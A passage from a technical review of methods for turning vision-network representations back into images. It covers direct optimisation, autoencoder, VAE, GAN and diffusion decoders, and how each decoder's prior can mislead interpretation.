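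Some difference between visualisations and photographs in the earliest layers is harmless, since a good picture of a cat need not have photographic texture. The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because those layers supposedly detect parts of objects. Unfamiliar images alone do not explain it, since photographs from a dataset with none of the network's training classes still resembled others of their own class more than the visualisations resembled photographs of the class they were meant to show. The test covered one visualisation method and the last-layer units of one network, with ten randomly chosen classes.

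A picture could pass this check and still be wrong. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, even though the cow doesn't affect the unit. VITAL might do better on the check because it matches activations in earlier layers directly, but it could make the same mistake if its reference images all show cows on grass.

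### What the highest activation leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even to a perfect search. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which inputs minimise and maximise a unit's activation, and what those activations are, and wants to predict the unit's response to a new input.

In a simple case, the input is a number between 0 and 1. One unit stays at zero until the input reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to one when the input is 1. Another rises steadily from zero to one as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at one. Both units have their lowest activation at an input of 0 and their highest at an input of 1. But at 0.5 the first is fully off and the second fully on, so a researcher who knows only this about the extremes cannot tell whether a unit's activation there is closer to its minimum or its maximum, and any prediction must be wrong by at least half the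 range for one of the two units.

The theorem extends this argument to neural networks in general, including trained ones, and to functions that only rise or only fall. A guarantee requires knowing much more about the unit, for example that it is a straight-line function of a single input or that its response changes very slowly.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every possible unit, but training may tend to produce units whose visualisations are informative. There is some evidence that they often are. In an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw a unit's visualisations could tell better than chance which of two photographs activated it strongly. The task was easy because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. People did even better when they saw strongly activating photographs instead of visualisations.

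In their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. If a visualisation shows a doughnut, a researcher can test photographs of doughnuts, tyres and other rings to find out which feature matters. The visualisation doesn't have to be right every time for this use, but researchers can still miss features that the search never produces.

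### The encoder changes the picture too

Noise can also reflect a property of the encoder. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran the same search on an ordinary CLIP image encoder and on versions made resistant to adversarial changes. One of their training methods alters each image by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, in whatever way moves its representation furthest. It then trains the encoder to keep the altered image's representation close to the original encoder's representation of the unaltered image.

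Each inversion started from a grey image with faint noise and took 500 steps towards the target representation. It used no smoothness penalty and only limited how far the image could move from its starting point. Inverting the ordinary encoder produced noise. Inverting the robust encoder produced recognisable subjects with roughly the right colours and layout, and sometimes small pieces of text, from a representation of only 640 numbers. Different random starts mostly gave the same content, slightly shifted or flipped left to right.

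They then inverted the representations of 100 photographs and used several encoders to measure how similar the results were to the originals, with 1 as a perfect match. The ordinary encoder's noisy inversions scored 0.99 on that same encoder but 0.07 on DINO, an encoder trained on images without captions. The robust encoder's inversions scored 1.00 on the robust encoder and 0.43 on DINO. A re-encoding check with the ordinary encoder would therefore have failed to detect the noise.

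Ordinary CLIP's representation of the photograph also matches many noisy images, and an unrestricted search finds those first. Robust training makes such matches much harder to find, so the search has to change larger shapes and colours. The difference therefore does not show that ordinary CLIP encodes less about the photograph. Pictures from the robust encoder also cannot substitute for pictures from the ordinary encoder, because they scored only 0.70 on the ordinary encoder.

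A regulariser can partly compensate for an encoder that isn't robust. Croce and colleagues also searched for images that matched a written caption, and ordinary CLIP again gave mostly noise. When they optimised 32 randomly altered views of the image together, changing colour and position and cutting out patches, the same encoder gave recognisable pictures. The robust versions of CLIP still gave better pictures, with much less high-frequency noise.

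## Autoencoder and VAE decoders

Direct optimisation runs a new search for every picture, using hand-chosen penalties. A trained decoder learns from many pairs of photographs and representations beforehand, then produces each picture in a single pass. Its prior comes mainly from the training photographs.

### Training on a frozen encoder

Such a decoder, D, learns to minimise the average of

‖x − D(Φ(x))‖²,

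the squared difference between the photograph's pixels and the picture's. The encoder Φ stays frozen, so whatever it discarded remains lost.

In an ordinary autoencoder, reconstruction error trains both the encoder and the decoder, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps rebuild the pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders on frozen layers of AlexNet, then repeated the training while letting AlexNet's weights change too. With trainable weights, the network could rebuild a photograph almost perfectly from CONV5, the last convolutional layer, whereas reconstructions from the frozen network lost fine detail. They treat this difference as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet loses because it learned to classify photographs rather than reconstruct them.

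Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, trained a classifier and a decoder together, penalising both wrong labels and poor reconstructions from the classifier's layers. On three image datasets, the classifier was at least as accurate as an ordinary one. Its layers may still differ from those of an ordinary classifier because training pushed them to be decodable, so pictures decoded from them are weak evidence about a network trained only to classify.

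### Colour and position in AlexNet

With AlexNet frozen, pictures reconstructed from the convolutional layers closely resembled the photographs, although fine detail faded with depth. The error roughly doubled between CONV5 and the next layer, FC6. Pictures from the last two layers, FC7 and FC8, were blurry but kept the colours and the rough positions of large objects.

The trained decoders show that AlexNet retains much of the information about colour and position at these depths. Mahendran and Vedaldi's direct search had lost both, which suggested that AlexNet discarded them. The search probably missed this information because changing an object's colour or position changes the late representations only slightly, so an approximate match can get both wrong.

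An experiment with an apple suggests that the colours came from the features rather than from the decoder's prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and decoded each version from FC8, which holds one score for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. The decoder recovered the colour each time, though a prior learned from ordinary photographs would be unlikely to produce a blue apple. The decoded images depended little on the five highest scores. Most of the recoverable information was in the small differences among the scores of unlikely classes.

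In another experiment, the prior clearly supplied the colours. The same researchers decoded HOG and two other hand-designed representations, all computed from greyscale images, and the decoders still produced colour pictures. Grass, trees, sky and sea often had the right colours, people sometimes stayed grey, and some objects had the wrong colour. The decoders for the three representations usually agreed on the colours, but they had all learned from the same photographs, so their agreement was not evidence that the representations contained colour.

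### Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP 2

Allakhverdov and colleagues used the same approach to compare newer encoders. Their decoder has four transformer blocks, which combine information from different patches, followed by layers that enlarge the result to the size of the original image. They trained a separate decoder for each encoder to minimize squared pixel error. The training set was 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with another 4,000 set aside for validation.

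A third encoder acts as the judge by encoding the original and the reconstruction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. SigLIP 2 scored higher than SigLIP at all four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels, whether the judge was CLIP or a larger SigLIP 2 model. The result with CLIP is more convincing, since a SigLIP 2 judge might favour details that its own family encodes well. The largest p-value in the 16 significance tests was about 0.0002, so chance is a poor explanation for the ranking, but p-values do not measure how large the differences are.

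The two families differed in training data as well as training objective. SigLIP was trained on the English part of a large web dataset, and SigLIP 2 on a multilingual part. SigLIP 2's training also added several objectives at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

The decoder also receives less than the full representation. Allakhverdov and colleagues divide each patch's vector by its length before decoding, to suppress unusually large vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the decoder cannot show anything that the encoder stores only in the lengths. This removes one of 768 degrees of freedom per patch, but it may affect the two encoders unequally. If SigLIP stored more in its vector lengths than SigLIP 2, the comparison would understate how much SigLIP retains.

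### When a better reconstruction means more information

The expected squared error of a decoder D on a representation h has two parts:

E‖x − D(h)‖² = E‖x − E[x|h]‖² + E‖E[x|h] − D(h)‖².

The first part is the error of the ideal decoder, which returns the conditional mean E[x|h]. This error depends on the encoder and the photographs but not on D. The second part is the additional error D makes compared with the ideal decoder.

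Suppose the ideal error is 0.10 for encoder A and 0.06 for encoder B, so B retains more about the pixels. If a small decoder adds 0.02 for A but 0.09 for B, the totals are 0.12 and 0.15, and A appears to retain more. This could happen if B stores the image in a form that is hard to decode. Using the same decoder design for both encoders does not make the added error equal.

One test is to make both decoders larger and train them on more photographs until their errors stop falling. If the gap between the encoders persists, the case that SigLIP 2 retains more information becomes much stronger. If the gap closes, SigLIP 2's representation was only easier to read. That would still be useful to know, because a later system with limited capacity might have the same difficulty as the small decoder. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, a later version of the SigLIP study, calls reconstructability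 a "proxy for retained information", which is more accurate than the original version's claim that it is a direct measure.

The autoencoders based on AlexNet show how much the decoder can matter. The best reconstructions came from the fourth layer rather than the first, although the fourth receives only what the first passes on. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the deeper decoders learned a better prior.

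A decoder can also fail completely. In *Readout Representation*, a search with the deep image prior often turned CLIP's activations into a picture of a single colour. CLIP uses these activations to match photographs to captions, so they must contain far more information than that.

Even with an ideal decoder, ranking encoders by squared error would not account for everything they retain. A patch of sky covers many more pixels than the lettering on a sign, so an encoder that kept the exact shade of blue could achieve a lower error than one that kept the words.

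A picture with high pixel error can still be informative. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) decoded DETR, an object detector, with a chain of networks. Each network learned to recover the activations one stage earlier, and the last one produced the image. Pictures decoded from DETR's later stages had a higher average error than the dataset's greyish average image, yet they still showed recognisable parts of the photographed objects. A decoder trained directly on pixel error could always return the average image, so the excess error must come from the decoding chain.

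### Editing colour in the representation

Allakhverdov and colleagues also changed the representation before decoding it. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and looked for one matrix Q that turned every patch vector f of an original photograph into the corresponding vector of the swapped one:

f* = Qf, with QᵀQ = I and QQ = I.

The first condition on Q means that Q preserves lengths and angles. The second means that applying Q twice restores the original, just as swapping the channels twice does. Such a matrix leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the directions perpendicular to them. For example, swapping the channels of a pixel with red 0.8 and blue 0.2 keeps their sum at 1.0 and changes red minus blue from 0.6 to −0.6. The paper calls these operations rotations, although they can also be reflections.

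They then applied Q to the representations of new photographs. The decoded pictures looked nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colour channels they had swapped before encoding. This is good evidence that SigLIP 2 encodes colour in a simple form, because they fitted Q without the decoder. The decoder had also been trained only on normal photographs, so its prior would favour natural colours over swapped ones.

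They also fitted a matrix that turned the representations of greyscale photographs into those of the colour originals. It worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours are predictable. They conclude that the encoder's feature space reflects which colours are plausible in the real world. A simpler explanation is that the features encode the presence of grass, and fitting the matrix to the paired photographs made it add green. Either way, the greyscale photograph contained no green, so the colour in the decoded picture was invented.

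### What a VAE leaves out

For each image, a VAE's encoder gives a mean μⱼ and a variance sⱼ² for every number in the code. The decoder receives a random draw z from that distribution. In the common version with Gaussian noise, which Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, training minimises the average of

‖x − D(z)‖² / (2σ²) + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − ln sⱼ²),

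if we hold σ² fixed and leave out constants. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero only when every image gives that same distribution, in which case the code carries no information. The setting σ² is the amount of pixel noise the model assumes, and a larger value makes reconstruction errors cheaper relative to the KL term.

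Suppose that animal photographs vary in three independent ways. With σ² = 1 and a linear encoder and decoder, the losses are as follows.

| Feature | Total pixel variance | Loss if left out | Reconstruction loss if encoded | KL cost | Total if encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 9 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| Coat colour | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Eye colour | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

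Encoding brightness and coat colour reduces the loss, but encoding eye colour increases it. The last row shows a weak code for eye colour, and a stronger one would increase the loss further. In this linear case, the model encodes a feature only if the feature's variance exceeds σ². If σ² were raised to 4, the model would stop encoding coat colour as well, and above 9 the decoder would return the same average picture for every photograph.

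In posterior collapse, part of the code has the same distribution for every image. It affects features that change few pixels or change them only slightly, however important those features are. If every pixel varies equally, a background of 10,000 pixels has 100 times the total variance of an eye that covers 100.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule for complete collapse to nonlinear networks. The researchers predict complete collapse when σ² exceeds the data's variance in its most variable direction. When they tested this on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term fell to zero once σ² reached 1, as predicted.

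Lucas and colleagues show that, in the linear case, the VAE objective has no poor local optima beyond those of the exact likelihood, although researchers often blame its KL term for collapse. The exact likelihood has no separate KL penalty, but if σ² is too high, the model still treats small variations as noise. Learning σ² along with the network's weights can bring these variations back as features. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes how, during training, part of the code collapses when the KL term pulls it towards the standard distribution more strongly than the reconstruction error pulls it away.

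A VAE's pictures can be blurry even when the code has not collapsed. Li and colleagues derive that the best output for a code z is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to produce z. The codes of similar images overlap, so the output blends those images' details. A larger σ² increases both the overlap and the blur.

### Separating what a representation fixes from what it leaves free

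To interpret a network using a VAE, *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) connects the two with an invertible network, which can run in either direction without losing information. The VAE is trained first, on photographs, to compress each image into a code z, for example of 128 numbers. The invertible network then takes z and the representation h from the network under study, and turns z into a list v of the same length. Training makes v follow a standard normal distribution whatever h is, so v should contain only the information in z that h does not determine.

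To decode h, they draw a random v, run the invertible network backwards to get a code z, and pass z to the VAE's decoder. They repeat this with new draws of v. As with the spoonbill pictures, h does not determine whatever changes from one picture to the next.

If z were a single number for the pose of a face, the backwards step could be

z = m(h) + s(h)v.

Training minimises ½v² + ln s(h), where v = (z − m(h))/s(h). The first term grows if the predicted pose m(h) is far from the real pose z relative to the spread s(h), and the second stops the spread from being larger than necessary. If h determines the pose, s(h) shrinks towards zero and every draw gives the same pose. If h contains no information about the pose, the draws cover the full range of poses in the training data.

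An ideal version would sample from the posterior over the images that the VAE can represent. In practice, if the VAE drops eye colour, the pictures cannot show whether h encodes it. If the invertible network fails to extract a property from h, that property varies across the pictures and h seems not to determine it. For faces and animals, Rombach and colleagues reduced the VAE's blur by learning σ² and by adding a feature comparison and an adversarial loss to the reconstruction term.

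They tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits with random colours. The colours were irrelevant to the task, so a trained classifier could discard them without losing accuracy. They used a second invertible network to translate the VAE's code into separate factors for the digit and the colours, and measured how much of each factor's variance the representation explained.

| Training step | Digit | Background colour |
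|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.6% | 38.4% |
| 36,000 | 36.1% | 2.8% |

We would expect this change from a classifier that learns to ignore colour. The percentages are more useful for comparing stages of training than as absolute measures, because nearly every picture already showed the correct digit at step 36,000, when the representation explained only 36% of the digit factor.

Pictures decoded from deeper layers of the face recognition network FaceNet varied more in pose. Ignoring pose is useful for recognising a person from any angle. But glasses worn in the original photograph remained visible in the pictures from every layer, including the last, which suggests that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity. Rombach and colleagues checked this by changing attributes in the VAE's code, decoding the edited face and passing it back through FaceNet. Changes to glasses and gender moved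 FaceNet's representation especially far. This supports their conclusion, but an edit can also alter related features. Changing gender, for example, also changed hair length.

The free part, v, can also serve as a control. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the classifier ResNet-101 labelled it a mountain lion. They kept v from the original photograph and replaced h with the representation of the altered one, so any change in the decoded picture had to come from h, apart from errors in the decoder. Pictures decoded from deeper layers looked progressively more like a mountain lion.

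## GAN decoders

A GAN decoder produces definite details where a decoder trained on pixel error would blur them, because its training penalises pictures that look unreal. Its pictures are sharper and easier to recognise, but it is harder to tell which details came from the representation.

### The adversarial loss

The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. Training alternates between two steps. First, the generator G turns a representation h into a picture, and the discriminator's weights change to reduce

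−log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(h))),

where x is the photograph that produced h. This sum is small when D is near 1 for the photograph and near 0 for the generated picture. Then the discriminator's weights stay fixed while the generator's weights change to reduce

−log D(G(h)).

Backpropagation carries the gradient through the discriminator to the picture's pixels, and from there to the generator's weights. With natural logarithms, a picture that the discriminator rates at 0.1 gives the generator a loss of 2.30, and one rated at 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) explains that training ideally ends with a generator whose images follow the same distribution as real ones, so that the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 for every image.

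The generator and discriminator do not always improve at the same rate, so Dosovitskiy and Brox temporarily stopped updating the discriminator when its loss fell below about a tenth of the generator's.

### Inverting AlexNet with three losses

The adversarial loss never compares the picture directly with the original photograph. To invert AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore combined it with two losses that do:

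λ₁‖G(h) − x‖² + λ₂‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − λ₃ log D(G(h)).

The first term compares pixels, and the second compares features computed by a fixed network C, the comparator. In the main version, C was AlexNet up to CONV5. The researchers then removed terms and judged by eye the pictures decoded from FC6.

| Losses used | Pictures from FC6 |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Blurry |
| Pixel and adversarial | Sharp, but showing the wrong objects |
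| Pixel and feature | Very noisy |
| Feature and adversarial | Good, with flaws at the borders and less stable training |
| All three | Best |

The adversarial loss suppresses the kind of noise that direct optimisation produces, the feature loss keeps the content close to the original, and the pixel loss mainly stabilises training.

The comparator also affects what the decoder erases. In a separate test with autoencoders, pictures had inexact colours when the comparator's training had made it insensitive to colour changes. With AlexNet as the comparator, fine details such as flower petals and a ship's sails were reproduced poorly. For FC6, replacing AlexNet with a similar network trained on video lowered the pixel error from 55% to 51% but raised the re-encoding error from 48% to 57%. Part of the good re-encoding score therefore came from training the decoder against AlexNet itself.

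The pixel loss also shows why adding random noise n to the generator's input did not give Dosovitskiy and Brox varied pictures of one vector. If Ḡ(h) is the average picture over all values of the noise, then

E‖G(h, n) − x‖² = ‖Ḡ(h) − x‖² + E‖G(h, n) − Ḡ(h)‖².

The last term measures how much the pictures differ, so variety increases the loss. The feature loss penalises varied features in the same way. Only the discriminator could reward variety, and it had just one real image per vector to learn from.

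### Searching a generator for a neuron's preferred image

A generator trained to invert one layer can also serve as the prior for feature visualisation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for the generator input, or code, y that maximises

Φₙ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where Φₙ is the activation of the chosen neuron. Their generator inverted FC6 of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. They kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations of its usual activation. The search changes only y, so every result is an image that the generator can draw, and the pictures looked far more realistic than those from earlier searches over pixels.

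To test whether the realism came from the generator alone, Nguyen and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The copies were cut into quarters and reassembled at random for one network, given swapped colour channels for another, and blurred for the third. Images generated for the ordinary-class neurons mostly showed coherent, natural-looking objects, while those for the altered-class neurons showed cut-up objects, strange colours or washed-out detail.

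This is good evidence that optimising for a neuron can override the generator's bias towards normal layout, colour and sharpness. It does not show that the search can produce an object missing from the generator's training data, because all the altered images came from ImageNet. The networks also shared CaffeNet's architecture, and image quality fell when the researchers visualised GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are built differently. Faces of people and animals came out poorly even on CaffeNet. The researchers also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, although they found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron.

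They suggest that if the picture for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to attend to grass. But the generator also learned from photographs of mowers on lawns, so it may add grass even if the neuron ignores it. Removing the grass from the picture and measuring the activation again would show whether the neuron responds to grass.

The search also returns too narrow a range of pictures. A follow-up paper, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), reports that different random starts often led to the same kind of image. For the "cardoon" neuron, which detects a thistle-like plant, this was a close-up of one plant against a green background. The training photographs that most strongly activated the neuron looked similar, but the class as a whole was much more varied. Adding a learned prior over codes and using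 a better generator gave more varied pictures.

### One neuron, two generators

A stronger test is to search for the same neuron's preferred image with two different generators. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this with neurons in macaque visual cortex. They used DeePSim (the generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox) and BigGAN (a GAN trained to draw ImageNet objects). They chose each new batch of images based on the firing rates measured for the previous batch.

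At one recording site in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, DeePSim generated a brown curved surface and BigGAN a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of images evoked about the same firing rate. Both contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN picture. A reader who saw only the BigGAN picture might have concluded that the neurons detected birds.

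The image regions that best predicted firing overlapped more between the two generators for the same site than for different sites, but the typical correlation was only 0.13. The final images were barely more similar overall for the same site (0.414) than for different sites (0.397).

The choice of generator also affected whether the search succeeded. In V1, an early visual area, DeePSim raised the firing rate significantly in all ten sessions and BigGAN in none. In the inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim succeeded in 67 of 106 sessions and BigGAN in 65. In artificial vision networks, DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, including the final one that classifies objects. BigGAN's pictures look more like photographs, but they were further from what these units respond to most.

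### Objects that a generator leaves out

A generator can fail to produce some kinds of content that its training data contain, a fault known as mode dropping. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured it with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes. They compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training photographs and summarised the difference as

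‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average numbers of pixels per class in the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of those numbers, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distances for bedrooms were as follows.

| Images compared with bedroom photographs | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of the photographs | 5.6 |

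Even StyleGAN, the best of the three GANs, generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. These counts alone cannot show whether the objects were missing or rendered too badly for the segmentation network to recognise.

To find out, Bau and colleagues tried to make the generator reproduce photographs that contained these objects. Searching for the right input code failed because the generator had 15 layers, so they inverted only its later layers. The later layers can make any image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot make an object, neither can the whole generator.

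They trained small networks to undo the generator one layer at a time, which gave a first guess at the code. They then adjusted the intermediate activations to match the photograph, with a penalty on large adjustments. This method recovered the pixels of the generator's own images almost perfectly. Large errors on real photographs are therefore probably due to limits of the generator, though the penalty may have kept the search from reaching some images that the later layers could produce.

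The reconstructions omitted large human figures entirely instead of distorting them. The researchers note that people were more common in the church photographs than some other classes, such as fountains, so rarity does not fully explain the omission.

The adversarial loss may explain this. Suppose a fifth of the photographs contain people. If a generator leaves people out and is otherwise perfect, an ideal discriminator rates its pictures at 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 0.44, for an average loss of 0.81. A perfect generator's loss is 0.69. If the generator instead draws people in a fifth of its pictures, but so badly that the discriminator rates those pictures at 0.01, the average loss is 1.48, much higher than if it had left people out. A convincing person would give a very low loss, but the generator may have to draw many bad ones first.

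### Why a clean omission misleads more than blur

A smudge on a church path in a decoded image suggests that the decoder could not determine what stood there. If the path is empty, the reader cannot tell whether the representation encodes an empty path or the generator cannot draw people.

Drawing more samples does not help. In the example of red and green objects, the representation multiplied the prior odds of green by four. If a generator's prior odds of drawing a person are zero, multiplying them by any finite factor still gives zero. Every sample then shows an empty path, and this agreement looks like certainty that no one is there. A re-encoding check may register the loss, but only as a slightly larger error that does not identify what is missing. A more informative test is to decode representations of photographs known to contain people and count how many of those people appear in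 the decoded pictures. If a simple classifier can find people in the representation but the pictures never show them, the decoder has left them out.

A generator can also substitute something else for the missing object. When Bau and colleagues used the bedroom generator to reconstruct a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the result resembled a bed with a white sheet.

The same limit applies when a GAN decodes a classifier's activations instead of reconstructing photographs. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) connected the classifier ResNet50 to a frozen StyleGAN2 trained on wild animal faces, and trained only a linear map between them. Pictures decoded from the first two of ResNet50's four main stages mostly kept a leopard's actual fur pattern, with slight blur at the second. At the third stage, the generator replaced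 this pattern with a new one and the picture became sharper again, so a reader could easily mistake the sharper fur for better evidence.

They compared the originals and the reconstructions using the features of another network, VGG19, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the third stage, the GAN scored 0.58 on animal faces, against 0.65 for direct optimisation. On varied ImageNet photographs, the best version with this generator scored 0.45, against 0.57 for direct optimisation. The activations therefore contained information that the GAN's pictures lacked, and the gap was wider for content outside the generator's training data. The GAN was faster, though, decoding 500 images in about six seconds, while direct optimisation took almost nine minutes.

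### PULSE and the prior over faces

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, designed the search method behind the cat and dog experiments. Their own version restores faces, by looking for a StyleGAN image that satisfies

‖S(G(z)) − s‖ ≤ ε,

where S shrinks an image, s is the small picture, z is the generator's code and ε is a small tolerance. Shrinking plays the part of the encoder here. At the largest setting, it turns a face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into one of 16 by 16, which leaves one number for every 4,096. Different random starts gave visibly different faces that all matched the same small picture.

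In a rating study at a lower resolution, PULSE's faces averaged 3.60 out of 5, close to 3.74 for real photographs. But when Menon and colleagues tried the method on more natural photographs, it showed a racial bias. Changing the region of codes that PULSE searched made no apparent difference to the bias, and neither did using more random starts. The share of searches that found a match ranged from 79.2% for Black faces to 90.2% for Latino or Hispanic faces, with 83.4% for white faces, but Menon and colleagues judged that this variation was not the main cause. A match is also weak evidence of likeness, since a face of the wrong race can still match the input picture when it is shrunk.

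Menon and colleagues concluded that PULSE's bias toward white faces probably came from StyleGAN. They cite an analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. They mention mode collapse, a generator's tendency to produce too little variety, only as something that may have worsened the bias. StyleGAN could produce Black faces but did so less often, so PULSE is better evidence of a skewed prior than of mode dropping. Jalal and colleagues' experiments with images of cats and dogs support this reading, because reversing the proportions in the training data reversed most of PULSE's errors.

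PULSE can also erase details in the small picture. When Menon and colleagues added noise to the picture, the search returned a clean face, because StyleGAN generates only realistic faces. This is useful for restoring photographs, but a decoder that did the same to a network's activations would hide any unusual features they encoded.

### Whether mode dropping persists

Newer GANs drop much less content, but they still drop some. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, trace this partly to the standard loss, which judges real and generated images separately. The generator can succeed by moving all its images just across one boundary between "fake" and "real", without covering every kind of real image. Their loss instead uses the difference between the discriminator's raw scores for each generated image and a real one, and penalises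 steep changes in those scores.

On a dataset with 1,000 equally common combinations of handwritten digits, a small network trained with the standard loss generated 693 of the combinations. The same network trained with the new loss and the same penalties generated all 1,000. StyleGAN2 generated 940.

Photographs have no such list of kinds to count, so researchers usually report recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones in another network's feature space. On small ImageNet images, Huang and colleagues' model reached a recall of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. On larger ones, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, and 0.57 and 0.59 for two diffusion-type models. A model can have a better score for overall image quality but lower recall. On one dataset, StyleGAN-XL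 had a slightly better quality score than Huang and colleagues' model, but its recall was 0.47, compared with 0.57.

Recall scores can be misleading. *M3-Score* (2026) describes an experiment that removed more and more kinds of content from a set of generated medical images. A common recall measure rose instead of falling at all twelve network layers used for the comparison. The measure sets its threshold for "close" from the distances between generated images, so removing some of them can loosen this threshold. A measure based on distances between real images fell at every layer, as it should. *CADMA* (2026) also finds that recall can overestimate coverage, and proposes separate scores for missing kinds of content and for lack of variety within a kind.

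Mode dropping is still a research problem in 2026. In a simple test, the method in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) increased variety within each kind of content but missed some kinds until the researchers added a second penalty. De Mitri and colleagues report that low diversity is still a typical problem when training data are scarce. This matters for decoders trained on specialised images such as medical scans.

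GANs have also kept improving. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, report the best ImageNet results for a one-step generator. But a better generator is not automatically a better decoder, and Huang and colleagues warn that their GAN lacks features that make inversion easy. Some recent tools use other generators to make counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to change a classifier's output. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses diffusion, and *LeapFactual* (2025) uses flow matching, a related method that learns to turn noise into images along smooth paths.

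## Diffusion decoders

GAN decoders often produce only one image for each representation. Diffusion decoders largely avoid this, so a researcher can sample many images from the same representation and see what varies among them.

### Removing noise step by step

Training mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε.

The number ᾱ is 1 for a clean photograph and falls towards 0 as the noise takes over. A network receives the noisy image x_t and learns to predict ε with the smallest squared error. This amounts to predicting the average of all the photographs that could lie under the noise, which Burns and Fridovich-Keil write as

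E[x₀|x_t] = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ) ∇log p(x_t)) / √ᾱ.

The gradient ∇log p(x_t), known as the score, points towards images that are more probable at noise level t. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards the predicted average.

Suppose a pixel is either black (−1) or white (+1), equally often. At ᾱ = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.14, which is nearly grey. At ᾱ = 0.9, the same value gives 0.74. Only the later steps settle the colour, so the random noise determines which colour appears. This lets a model trained on squared error produce sharp and varied pictures.

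The flow-matching decoder of Perera and colleagues can return only an approximate average in a single step. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, its single-step images had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 50.8. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, and lower is better. With 20 evaluations of the decoder, the FID fell to 4.2, although the pixels became slightly less accurate.

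### Three ways to use a representation

To draw pictures of a representation h, the sampler needs a different score:

∇log p(x_t|h) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(h|x_t).

The first term is the prior, and the second pulls the picture towards images that would produce h.

One approach is to train a diffusion model on pairs of photographs and their representations, h. The model learns the prior from the photographs, and learns from the pairs how much weight to give the prior relative to h. This leaves the least room for arbitrary choices, but it requires a new model for each representation.

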